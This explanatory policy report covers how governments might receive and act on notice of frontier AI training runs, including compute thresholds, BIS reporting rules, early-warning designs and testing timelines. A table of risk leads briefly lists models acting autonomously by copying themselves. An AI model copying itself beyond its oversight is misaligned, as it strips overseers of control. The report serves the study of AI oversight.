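# How governments would act on early notice of a frontier training run

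## What is early notice of a frontier training run?

Early notice of a frontier training run is information a government receives about a very large AI model before its release, and ideally before or during its training. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a general-purpose model at or near the largest scale yet attempted. Notice can come from the model's developer or from a compute provider, which rents out or operates the data centers where training takes place. Governments long had no such notice and learned of a powerful new model from the company's blog post announcing it, according to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025).

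The usefulness of a notice depends a good deal on when it arrives, because the facts an agency would most want don't exist until late in the process.

### The stages of a run

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring the errors in its predictions and adjusting the weights to reduce them. The trained weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without repeating the training or paying for it.

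The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, then corresponds to the car's speed.

There are two common ways to estimate the total computation in a training run. The first is to multiply the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP if they ran at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days. The second is to count roughly six operations per model weight for each word fragment in the training text. A compute provider can attempt the first calculation, but normally only the developer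 has the figures needed for the second.

To plan a run, the developer chooses a design, collects and cleans data, tries out ideas in small experiments and reserves the chips. The next stage is pre-training, a long computation on a large and varied dataset that gives the model its general abilities. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by training it further on specialized data, rewarding the answers that people prefer, or teaching it to use software tools. The developer then tests the model for dangerous capabilities and checks how strong its safeguards are, though it can also test partly trained versions earlier. When it releases the model, the developer may give access to everyone or to a few chosen customers, or publish the weights.

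For legal purposes, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, and count anything its developer does to it afterwards as work on the same model. Because a developer must reserve its chips in advance, the Commission expects it to estimate the total FLOP before the run begins.

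Notice at the planning stage gives an agency months to prepare, but the model does not exist yet. Once pre-training is under way, the agency can test partially trained versions. After post-training, it can examine a model close to the one users will get, but it may have only weeks to do so.

### What the provider and the developer know

A compute provider knows who signed the contract, who pays, where the chips are, and how many of each type the customer has reserved and for how long. From this it can calculate the maximum FLOP the customer could have used, but it doesn't necessarily know what the chips were doing. A large cluster may be used to train one large model or several smaller ones, or to answer questions from millions of users, which over time can take more computation than the training did. The customer named on the contract may also be a reseller or another company's subsidiary.

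For the largest clusters, size alone may indicate a frontier training run. Belfield argued in early 2025 that a cluster drawing one gigawatt of power made economic sense only for such a run. That judgment reflects the economics of the time, so it is a weak basis for a rule.

The developer knows far more. Belfield's list of what a company could report before training includes:

- the expected start and end dates and the expected FLOP;
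- the data, including whether it contains biological sequences, which would bear on the risk of help with biological weapons;
- the capabilities the company expects, and whether they approach a level it regards as dangerous;
- the location and ownership of the cluster, and the measures that protect it;
- who will test the model, and how many weeks they will have.

Belfield argues for asking companies for this information because they already have all of it, and writing it down is a small burden compared with the run itself. The expected capabilities are only a forecast. Belfield accepts that surprises happen during training, and so would also ask how the company plans to watch for them.

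An agency can check some of these figures against each other. The dates, FLOP, quantity of data and expected capability should be in plausible proportion, and if they aren't, the agency has a reason to ask questions. A compute provider's record of chips and days would be a further, independent check on the developer's figures. But some of the largest developers, including Google, train in their own data centers, so they have no separate compute provider whose records could serve as that check.

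In EU law, the "provider" of a model is the company that develops it and puts it on the market, not the company that rents out the chips.

### Why governments use a threshold

A reporting threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer or compute provider must report a training run. It is an easy way for agencies to avoid getting a report on every model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes three advantages: a company can estimate the computation before training, others can verify the figure afterwards, and a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms, which cannot afford runs of that size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first such threshold, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point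 operations (FLOP).

A run's size also roughly indicates how capable the model will be. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as runs grow, a relationship researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The article argues that all-or-nothing is often the measure that matters, which seems right for an agency worried about a working cyberattack.

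The relationship between computation and capability also changes over time. The article cites estimates that better methods have the same effect as doubling computation every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer at the end of the period could match a 10^25 FLOP run from the start with about a sixteenth of the computation. Post-training weakens the relationship further because it can add a good deal of capability with comparatively little computation.

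Training runs grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold catches more models each year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. A fixed threshold can therefore give an agency too many reports on models that are no longer remarkable, while missing smaller models that have become dangerous.

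Companies may also deliberately stay below the threshold. In 2023, after a series of expert workshops, the policy researchers Helen Toner and Timothy Fist compared this to banking. US banks must report transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid attention split large sums into smaller ones. Toner and Fist concluded that thresholds were useful but not enough by themselves. Tech Policy Press took a similar view of the 2026 US rules, describing a compute threshold as "a screen, not a definition of risk".

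Governments could measure capability directly instead of using FLOP. A US executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Capability is closer to what a government cares about, but it can't be tested until there is a model, so a capability test cannot by itself trigger a notice before training starts. FLOP is a rough signal, but it remains the most practical one for that purpose.

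### What an agency could do

There are six possible responses, and each calls for different facts.

| Response | What the agency does | What it most needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Arranges tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release | When training ends; the developer's own results |
| Review of a foreign customer | Finds out who is renting the chips, and on whose behalf | Identity and ownership of the customer; chips and duration |
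| Help with security | Warns the company of threats and helps it protect the weights | Location of the cluster; protections already in place |
| Preparing defenders | Gives hospitals, banks, utilities and others time, or early access to the model, to repair weak points | Expected capabilities; likely release date |
| Restriction | Delays or limits release, export or access | Evidence of danger; a legal ground for acting |
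| No action | Records the notice and leaves the run alone | Enough to judge that the run is unremarkable |

A compute provider's report gives an agency much of what it needs to review a foreign customer. It is much less useful for testing, because it contains no test results or release date. The agency has to get those from the developer, and the report mainly helps it identify which developer to contact.

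Early notice of a training run's dates matters most for testing and for preparing defenders. A government body that tests advanced models, often called an AI safety institute, can keep staff available if it knows when training will finish. Belfield adds that national cyber agencies could use the same notice to deter espionage or sabotage during the run.

Restriction is the most drastic response, but its best-known use so far did not depend on notice of a training run. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, calls the step unprecedented. Both models were finished, so people could already examine their abilities. A report that training had just begun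 would provide much weaker grounds for restriction.

"No action" can mean that an official read a report, compared it with earlier ones and sensibly decided that nothing needed doing, or that the report sat unread in a mailbox. It can be hard to tell from outside which happened.

### Authority, staff and procedure

Before it can respond, an agency needs legal authority, staff and a procedure. Having one of them does not supply the others.

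Legal authority is the power to demand information, gain access to a model or stop something from happening. The June 2026 order states that it does not create mandatory licensing of AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration would have needed a statute to create a permit system lawfully.

Staff means people who can interpret a report and run the tests, with security clearances where the work requires it. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has broad formal powers. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy organization Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead.

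A procedure sets out who reads a notice, how quickly, whom they tell and who decides. Without one, even capable officials improvise. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, saw this in how Washington handled new models in mid-2026. He told Politico that the government had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving releases and complained that nobody had hired the necessary experts, according to PYMNTS, a business news site that reproduced his remarks.

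Different responses require different combinations of legal authority and staff. Testing a model by agreement with its developer requires little legal authority but many specialists. A restriction may need only a few officials to issue it, but a court can strike it down if the government lacks the authority to impose it. Even a decision to do nothing requires someone competent to make it.

### Who receives notice in December 2026

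Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the systemic-risk criterion. The Commission's AI Office has received information from developers since 2025, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission web page. The United States relies on voluntary arrangements. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists five developers that have agreed to testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A further voluntary framework, under the June order, dates from August, but the White House had not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also depends on developers' consent for access to unreleased models.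 Neither the EU's notification duty nor the June order requires a compute provider to report a customer's training run.

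## What has to happen between a report and a response?

An agency that receives notice of a frontier training run has to take in the report (intake), sort it by urgency and decide which office should handle it (triage), and send it there (routing). It then asks the company for whatever is missing, checks the answers (verification) and decides on a response. Afterwards someone has to follow up. Several agencies would probably share these jobs, and a report can get lost at each handover.

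Two designs published in 2024 describe much of the process between a report and a response. One starts with the discovery that a model can do something dangerous, while the other also covers simple notice that a training run is planned or under way.

### Finders, coordinators and defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system for the US government, drawing on interviews with 66 experts. A dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software, can be used for attack or defense. The system is modeled on a cybersecurity practice in which whoever discovers a flaw reports it privately, so that it can be fixed before attackers learn of it.

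Finders are the people who first notice the capability, usually the developer's testers but sometimes outside researchers or government staff. They report to a coordinator, an office that sorts reports and passes on the serious ones. Defenders are those who can reduce the danger, including federal agencies, AI companies and compute providers.

The proposal works through a cyber example:

1. A developer tests a model partway through its training run and finds a leap in its ability to detect and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
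2. The developer tells the coordinator, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect power plants, banks and the like.
3. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Meanwhile the developer tightens security around the model and plans limits on its use.
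4. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws across several sectors, so that operators can patch them.
5. A year later a hostile state trains a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

The example optimistically assumes that the developer looks for the capability in the middle of the run and reports it promptly, and that nobody else catches up for a year. According to the proposal, success requires either that hostile actors don't know about the capability or that they have no access to a model that has it. Theft of the weights, or a rival's release two months later, would leave much less time for patching.

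The proposal also suggests a lead agency for each kind of risk:

| Risk | Proposed lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Cyberattacks | CISA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Energy Department |
| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA |
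| Models acting autonomously, for instance by copying themselves | A team in the coordinator's own office |

Each lead would run a standing working group, so the coordinator could send a report to all the relevant agencies at once. No existing agency is the obvious lead for the risk in the last row. If a danger could kill hundreds of people or more, the president and the National Security Council would take over coordination.

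No agency is the obvious choice to house the coordinator either. The longer proposal lists four candidates. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, condenses the same plan for Congress and picks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. BIS was already receiving developers' reports under President Biden's order.

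### The responsible-reporting framework

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) deals more directly with notice of training runs. Under its framework, developers would give only governments a description of their current and upcoming runs, including the computation, data and training methods. Test results and safety measures would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports.

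The framework lists four things a government might do on receiving a report:

- consult its own specialists, for example in national security or public health;
- ask the developer for additional information;
- request further safety tests or conduct them itself;
- recommend changes to regulatory standards, such as the compute threshold.

These are mostly ways of finding out more. Stopping a release isn't on the list.

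The two designs differ on who should receive reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* favors one central office, while Kolt and colleagues think that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients in their own fields. The central office looks like the better choice for a bare notice of a training run, because a report of 100,000 chips running for three months doesn't indicate which agency should receive it, whereas a report of a biological capability would go to the health agencies.

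The proposals also differ on what reports should contain. The early-warning proposal would leave out model architecture, datasets and training techniques, because thieves working for a competitor would want them. Kolt and colleagues would give all three to governments. Leaving them out probably makes companies more willing to report, but an agency that doesn't know a model is being trained on biological sequences has less reason to call in biologists.

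### How each step can fail

Someone has to be responsible for receiving reports. In 2024 the early-warning proposal found no clear place in the US government to send a voluntary report. Companies also feared leaks, and employees who wanted to report had no whistleblower protection. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A compute provider and a developer may also report the same training run under different names, and an official has to recognize that both notices refer to one run.

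**Triage.** CISA already sorts software flaws into categories such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act", and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes adapting that scheme for AI. The office it proposes would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year on a budget of about $8 million. People would need to agree on what the labels mean, since one official might use "high" for a danger of ten deaths and another for a thousand. A bare notice of a training run is harder to sort because it gives no capability to rate. Officials would have to go by the size of the run, the customer's identity and the developer's previous model.

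Several of the experts interviewed for the proposal also warned that a system built to catch sudden jumps could miss a danger that builds up through small improvements.

**Routing.** The design makes CISA the lead for cyber risks. In April 2026, however, CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its cyber abilities, Axios reported in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI. Britain thus had a testing body that could give other agencies access, while access in Washington seems to have depended on separate arrangements. CISA also lacked someone to receive a report, because it had not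 replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

The office that receives the report asks the developer for test results, a release date and perhaps access to the model. Unless the law requires it to respond, the developer can decline or delay. Even a willing company will want terms for sharing this. The voluntary framework under the June 2026 order was supposed to settle confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). If those terms aren't in place when the notice arrives, lawyers have to negotiate them while the run continues.

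An agency has to verify a report before acting on it, because developers may misreport by accident or on purpose. Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to detect it. An agency can also run its own tests, though a test written for one company's model may be hard to adapt to another's.

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting other officials. The NSA also helps design the classified tests used to make that decision. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that no outsider can catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as assessors and acknowledges that this would take more time and resources.

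An identifiable person has to decide how to respond. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the August framework gives the review to various administration officials instead of one agency. That brings in more expertise, but the officials may each wait for someone else to act. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI threats, recommends drawing up response plans in advance and researching what an emergency response would require, such as the locations of major data centers and the ability to shut one down quickly.

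Somebody has to follow up to check that operators installed the patches and that the developer made the changes it promised. Further training may also make an earlier test result out of date. The White House order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury Department to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but it creates nothing comparable for biological risks.

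### A time budget

The length of a training run gives a rough idea of how much of this chain can be completed before the model's release. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example, running at 40 percent of full speed, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 145 days.

This example assumes that the developer spends another 60 days on post-training and its own tests before release. It also assumes that the government needs 70 days: 10 for triage and routing, 30 to agree on access and 30 for testing. The 30 days for testing match the longest period of access in the June order, but the other figures are guesses.

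BIS proposed quarterly reports in 2024. If each report listed only the runs that began in the previous 91 days, BIS would learn of a run up to 91 days after it started, and about 45 days after on average.

| When the notice arrives | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | 119 days before release; 49 to spare | 235 days before release; 165 to spare |
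| At the start | 89 days before release; 19 to spare | 205 days before release; 135 to spare |
| Quarterly report, 45 days after the start | 44 days before release; 26 too few | 160 days before release; 90 to spare |
| Quarterly report, 91 days after the start | 2 days after release | 114 days before release; 44 to spare |

Quarterly reporting leaves enough time to respond to the long training run, but usually not to the short one. If start dates fall evenly across the quarter, about two thirds of the short runs will have finished pre-training before the report arrives. Only those that begin in the last 19 days of the quarter, about one in five, leave enough time for every step between report and response. A quarterly report that also listed planned runs would leave enough time much more often.

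The spare days are of limited use because the agency has to wait for a model to test. With notice at the start of the long run, officials could finish triage and agree access by day 40. They would then wait until pre-training ended on day 145, test for 30 days and have 30 days left before release. Notice a year earlier would still leave 30 days after testing, but it would give officials more time to book testers, obtain clearances and settle terms. To start testing sooner, the agency would need partly trained versions of the model, which only the developer can supply.

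The results depend on the size of the cluster. With 300,000 of the same chips, the 10^26 run takes about ten days, so notice at the start leaves no slack. As clusters grow, notice before the start matters more for runs of a given size.

A standing access agreement can help as much as an earlier notice. Settling terms in advance shortens the chain from 70 days to 40, so even the average quarterly report on the short run arrives with four days to spare. CAISI's existing agreements with five developers are valuable partly for this reason. An agency with no prior agreement that first hears of a model when a 30-day access period opens would spend the whole period on triage and negotiation.

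### What a bare notice can support

An agency that knows only a company's name, a number of chips, dates and a location can reserve testers, warn the company of known threats, look up a foreign customer and compare the run with earlier ones. Two of the four responses in the responsible-reporting framework, consulting specialists and recommending a new threshold, need nobody's consent, though the specialists would have little information to work with.

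Notice that a large model is in training gives defenders such as hospitals and electricity companies little to act on beyond the security work they should be doing anyway. In an emergency, officials could use the notice to locate the data center, but it wouldn't give them the power to shut it down.

A government can get more if the developer cooperates, especially early test results and access to partly trained versions of the model. The cyber example depends entirely on this kind of help. A cooperative compute provider can add protection against theft, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that the provider could also refuse to host a model.

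American practice in 2026 has moved away from mid-run testing. The June order lets developers ask whether a model still under development would be covered. But Nolan reports that officials told companies in August to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints (partly trained versions). A developer could still report an alarming result sooner, as in the cyber example, but the review would come near the end. Open-weight models, whose weights are published, appear to be outside the framework.

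Some responses have to wait for the finished model, or something very close to it. Testers can't judge the final safeguards until the developer has built them, and a restriction would usually require evidence from the finished model. Defenders searching their own systems for flaws also get the most from the finished model. In the time budget above, they would have at most 60 days for this before release, and only 30 if they waited for the government's tests, while the cyber example allows a year. Much of the patching would therefore happen after release, unless the developer delayed the release or gave defenders the model first.

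## What did US agencies do with mandatory reports in 2024?

In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning very large AI models. The survey was the first use of a US legal duty to report frontier training runs. Companies answered, but public documents don't show who in government read the answers or whether any answer led to a test, a security visit or other action. A rule that would have required regular reports never took effect.

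### What companies had to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023).

The developers' duty applied to companies building "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to build them. These were broadly trained models that might perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Each company had to report, on an ongoing basis:

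- training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and the measures protecting them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to improve them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, tools for influencing events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 didn't require companies to run such tests.

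Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This included compute providers, but the order's list of what to report did not include their customers or what those customers were training. A separate proposal dealt with foreign customers.

The order set temporary reporting thresholds, which Commerce could change. They covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences. They covered a cluster if it had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, was in a single data center and had sufficiently fast connections between its machines. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples has exactly that speed.

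*The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, put the cluster threshold at around 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That figure assumes the chip's speed with sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the arithmetic. Without the shortcut, the number is closer to 100,000.

Few if any models in use at the time had passed the model threshold. Training GPT-3 had taken about 1/318 of that much computation, and a Biden official reportedly said at a briefing that the threshold would probably cover the next generation of models. The first reports would therefore have dealt mainly with plans and runs in progress, which was useful for early notice but probably left officials with few test results.

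### What section 705 allows

The legal basis for the reports was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president secure supplies for national defense. The section lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can also inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, as far as administering the act requires. The president had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS.

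The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of defense-relevant industries, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. A more typical survey covered how much US industries depend on older types of chips from Chinese companies. Requiring AI companies to report indefinitely was a new use of the power.

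Section 705 lets the government do little about a worrying answer except ask more questions. If a developer reported that its partly trained model could help design a pathogen, BIS could demand details and perhaps inspect the data center to see how the company protected the weights. It could not use section 705 to stop the run, delay the release or order better security.

Title I of the same act, which lets the president give some contracts priority and allocate materials, might in theory go further. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government is unlikely to use it to control AI development and that doing so would be unprecedented. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its priority powers to get more masks and ventilators made.

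Commerce described its aims modestly. Saif Khan, then an adviser at the department who would criticize Washington's improvised approvals in 2026, told a House hearing in December 2023 that the use of the act was "really just an information gathering exercise", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, had complained that the order was moving the country toward an approval process.

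Opponents also questioned whether the act covered AI reports. Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in June 2024 that Congress had meant the act for wartime supplies. Raimondo replied that defense technology now included AI, data centers and drones, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the reporting duty. The Institute for Law & AI found the main legal objections weak, though it thought such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 might be executive overreach.

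### What is known about the 2024 reports

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced on January 26, 2024 that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its survey the same day, as it later confirmed in the Federal Register (2024).

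By September, Commerce had received initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. BIS does not appear to have published how many companies answered, how many runs they reported, or a summary of the results.

In September BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a wide range given that it had sent out its survey more than seven months earlier. BIS may have been deliberately vague, because section 705 makes the answers confidential. The government can publish them only if the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense.

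Public documents also don't show who read the answers, or whether specialists in biology, cybersecurity or AI testing saw them. The September proposal lists a contact in BIS's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, so that office may have handled the survey too.

According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, Raimondo said in 2024 that the US AI Safety Institute, also part of Commerce, would test all new advanced models before release. BIS could have used the survey to tell the institute which models to expect and when, but there is no public evidence that it did.

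Confidentiality makes the lack of evidence hard to interpret. Officials may have studied every answer and quietly warned a company about weak security, or they may have filed the answers and done nothing more. There is weak evidence for the second possibility. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which promoted the proposed rule in September, mentioned the survey only as a pilot. Even a general description of a useful result from the survey would have strengthened the case for more reports.

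Outsiders also had trouble getting records about the policy. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued in January 2024 for documents explaining why the administration had invoked the act. Commerce and NIST had not answered its November 2023 request, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024).

### The rule BIS proposed in September 2024

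The proposed rule would have replaced the one-time survey with quarterly reports. It also changed some of the order's technical conditions.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 FLOP | Same threshold, in a separate survey |
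| Maximum speed of cluster | 10^20 FLOP per second | More than 10^20 FLOP per second, without sparsity |
| Connections within cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

A company above either threshold would email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. The first email would only have to identify the planned training runs or clusters. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

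The six-month outlook would have helped a great deal, because the quarterly reports in the earlier time budget listed only runs that had already begun. Under the BIS proposal, a company that had decided by April to start a run on September 1 would include it in the April 15 notice. If BIS sent its questions the same day, it would have the answers by May 15, 109 days before the run started.

BIS could still have learned of a run only after it ended if the company decided on it shortly before starting. If the company decided on April 20 to begin a run on May 1, BIS might not hear of it until July 15, and might not get details until August 14. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the 100,000-chip cluster would have ended long before July 15.

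The proposal gave companies deadlines but set none for BIS to send its questions, read the answers or pass them to another agency. BIS estimated only the companies' time on the reports, which it put at 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread across 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

BIS's questions had to cover training, weights, test results and other matters of safety or national security, but they could also cover other subjects. The Institute for Law & AI considered this an extremely broad power to gather information. BIS could have used it to ask for the expected release date, which testers need in order to plan but the order did not list.

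### What BIS wanted the information for

The purposes that BIS gave all related to defense industry, which fits the law it was using:

- deciding whether the government needed to stimulate the development of AI models, or support particular kinds;
- judging which models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment and other defense products;
- preparing for hostile use of AI, which might mean investing in defense companies, countering dangerous capabilities or ensuring that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

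Only the last of these comes close to the responses that early notice is supposed to make possible, and it leaves open practical questions such as who would counter a dangerous capability and with what powers. BIS did not commit to testing a model or visiting a company after a worrying report.

*Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, suggested that the reports would also give the government advance notice of activities it might want to restrict from export to China. That is plausible, since BIS runs export controls, but BIS did not give this as a purpose in its proposal.

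The public had until October 11 to comment. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Chaudhry (2024) warned that important developments could happen within days, between quarterly reports. Chaudhry proposed that companies report unexpected dangerous capabilities within a week, and that their employees have a confidential way to contact BIS. A one-week deadline would have helped with sudden discoveries only if BIS had someone ready to deal with them.

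The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called for a larger role for other public bodies and outside testers in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, arguing that AI was not an emergency and that the reports would endanger trade secrets.

### Could BIS have coordinated a response?

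*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argued in mid-2024 that no US body had both the task and the resources to coordinate a response. According to the paper, BIS could receive reports but could not share information obtained under section 705 on the scale an early-warning system might need. It also argued that existing candidates for the coordinating role probably lacked the staff to sort large numbers of reports.

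This criticism is about capacity. BIS may also have shared little in practice, but there is no public account of what it passed on in 2024.

BIS carries out many of its industry surveys at the request of other agencies, including the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA, and sometimes adds questions to suit them. An agency that asks for a survey normally has a use for the results. But the AI survey came from a presidential order, and section 4.2 of the order did not assign any agency to act on the answers.

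BIS does not appear to have replied directly to the criticism. In September 2024 Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, said "we are developing a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier", which suggests the system was unfinished. Raimondo had asked Congress in June for more tools for BIS, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. Neither official explained in these statements who would have dealt with an alarming report.

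### The end of the reporting duty

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had not finished its rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, and a federal rule tracker still showed it as a proposal in February 2026. There is no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal.

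Even if the rule had taken effect at the end of 2024, the first reports would have been due on January 15, five days before the revocation. The duty therefore seems to have produced one round of survey answers and no regular reports.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but it did not repeal section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Lawfare later listed the Act among the laws that the Trump administration might use to make companies submit models for vetting, though it found the legal question hard to assess. The government has not publicly explained what it did with the 2024 answers.

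## Would notice lead to government testing before release?

Notice would probably lead to a test if the developer already has an agreement with CAISI, though the agreement would matter more than the notice. Without an agreement, officials who hear of a frontier training run can ask for a test but can't readily carry one out. An AI safety institute needs the model, terms of access and available staff. Only the developer can supply the model, and it has to accept the terms.

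Officials would find it harder to arrange a test if the notice came from a compute provider. The provider may identify a customer that has rented 100,000 chips for three months, but it normally has no right to hand over that customer's model. Officials would have to approach the customer, which might be a foreign company with no interest in cooperating.

Testers can download open-weight models without permission, but only after release, when everyone else can too. CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose weights are public, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

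### What notice during training adds

Early notice would mainly give government testers time to prepare. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month if the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, and developers don't schedule their releases to spread out the testing work.

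Suppose an institute has one team for cyber tests, each test takes 30 days, and three developers finish models in the same week. If the team tests the models one at a time, it will start on the last one about 60 days after that model was ready, and the developer may well release it before then. With four months' notice, the institute could borrow specialists from other agencies or agree with the developers on a shorter set of tests for each model.

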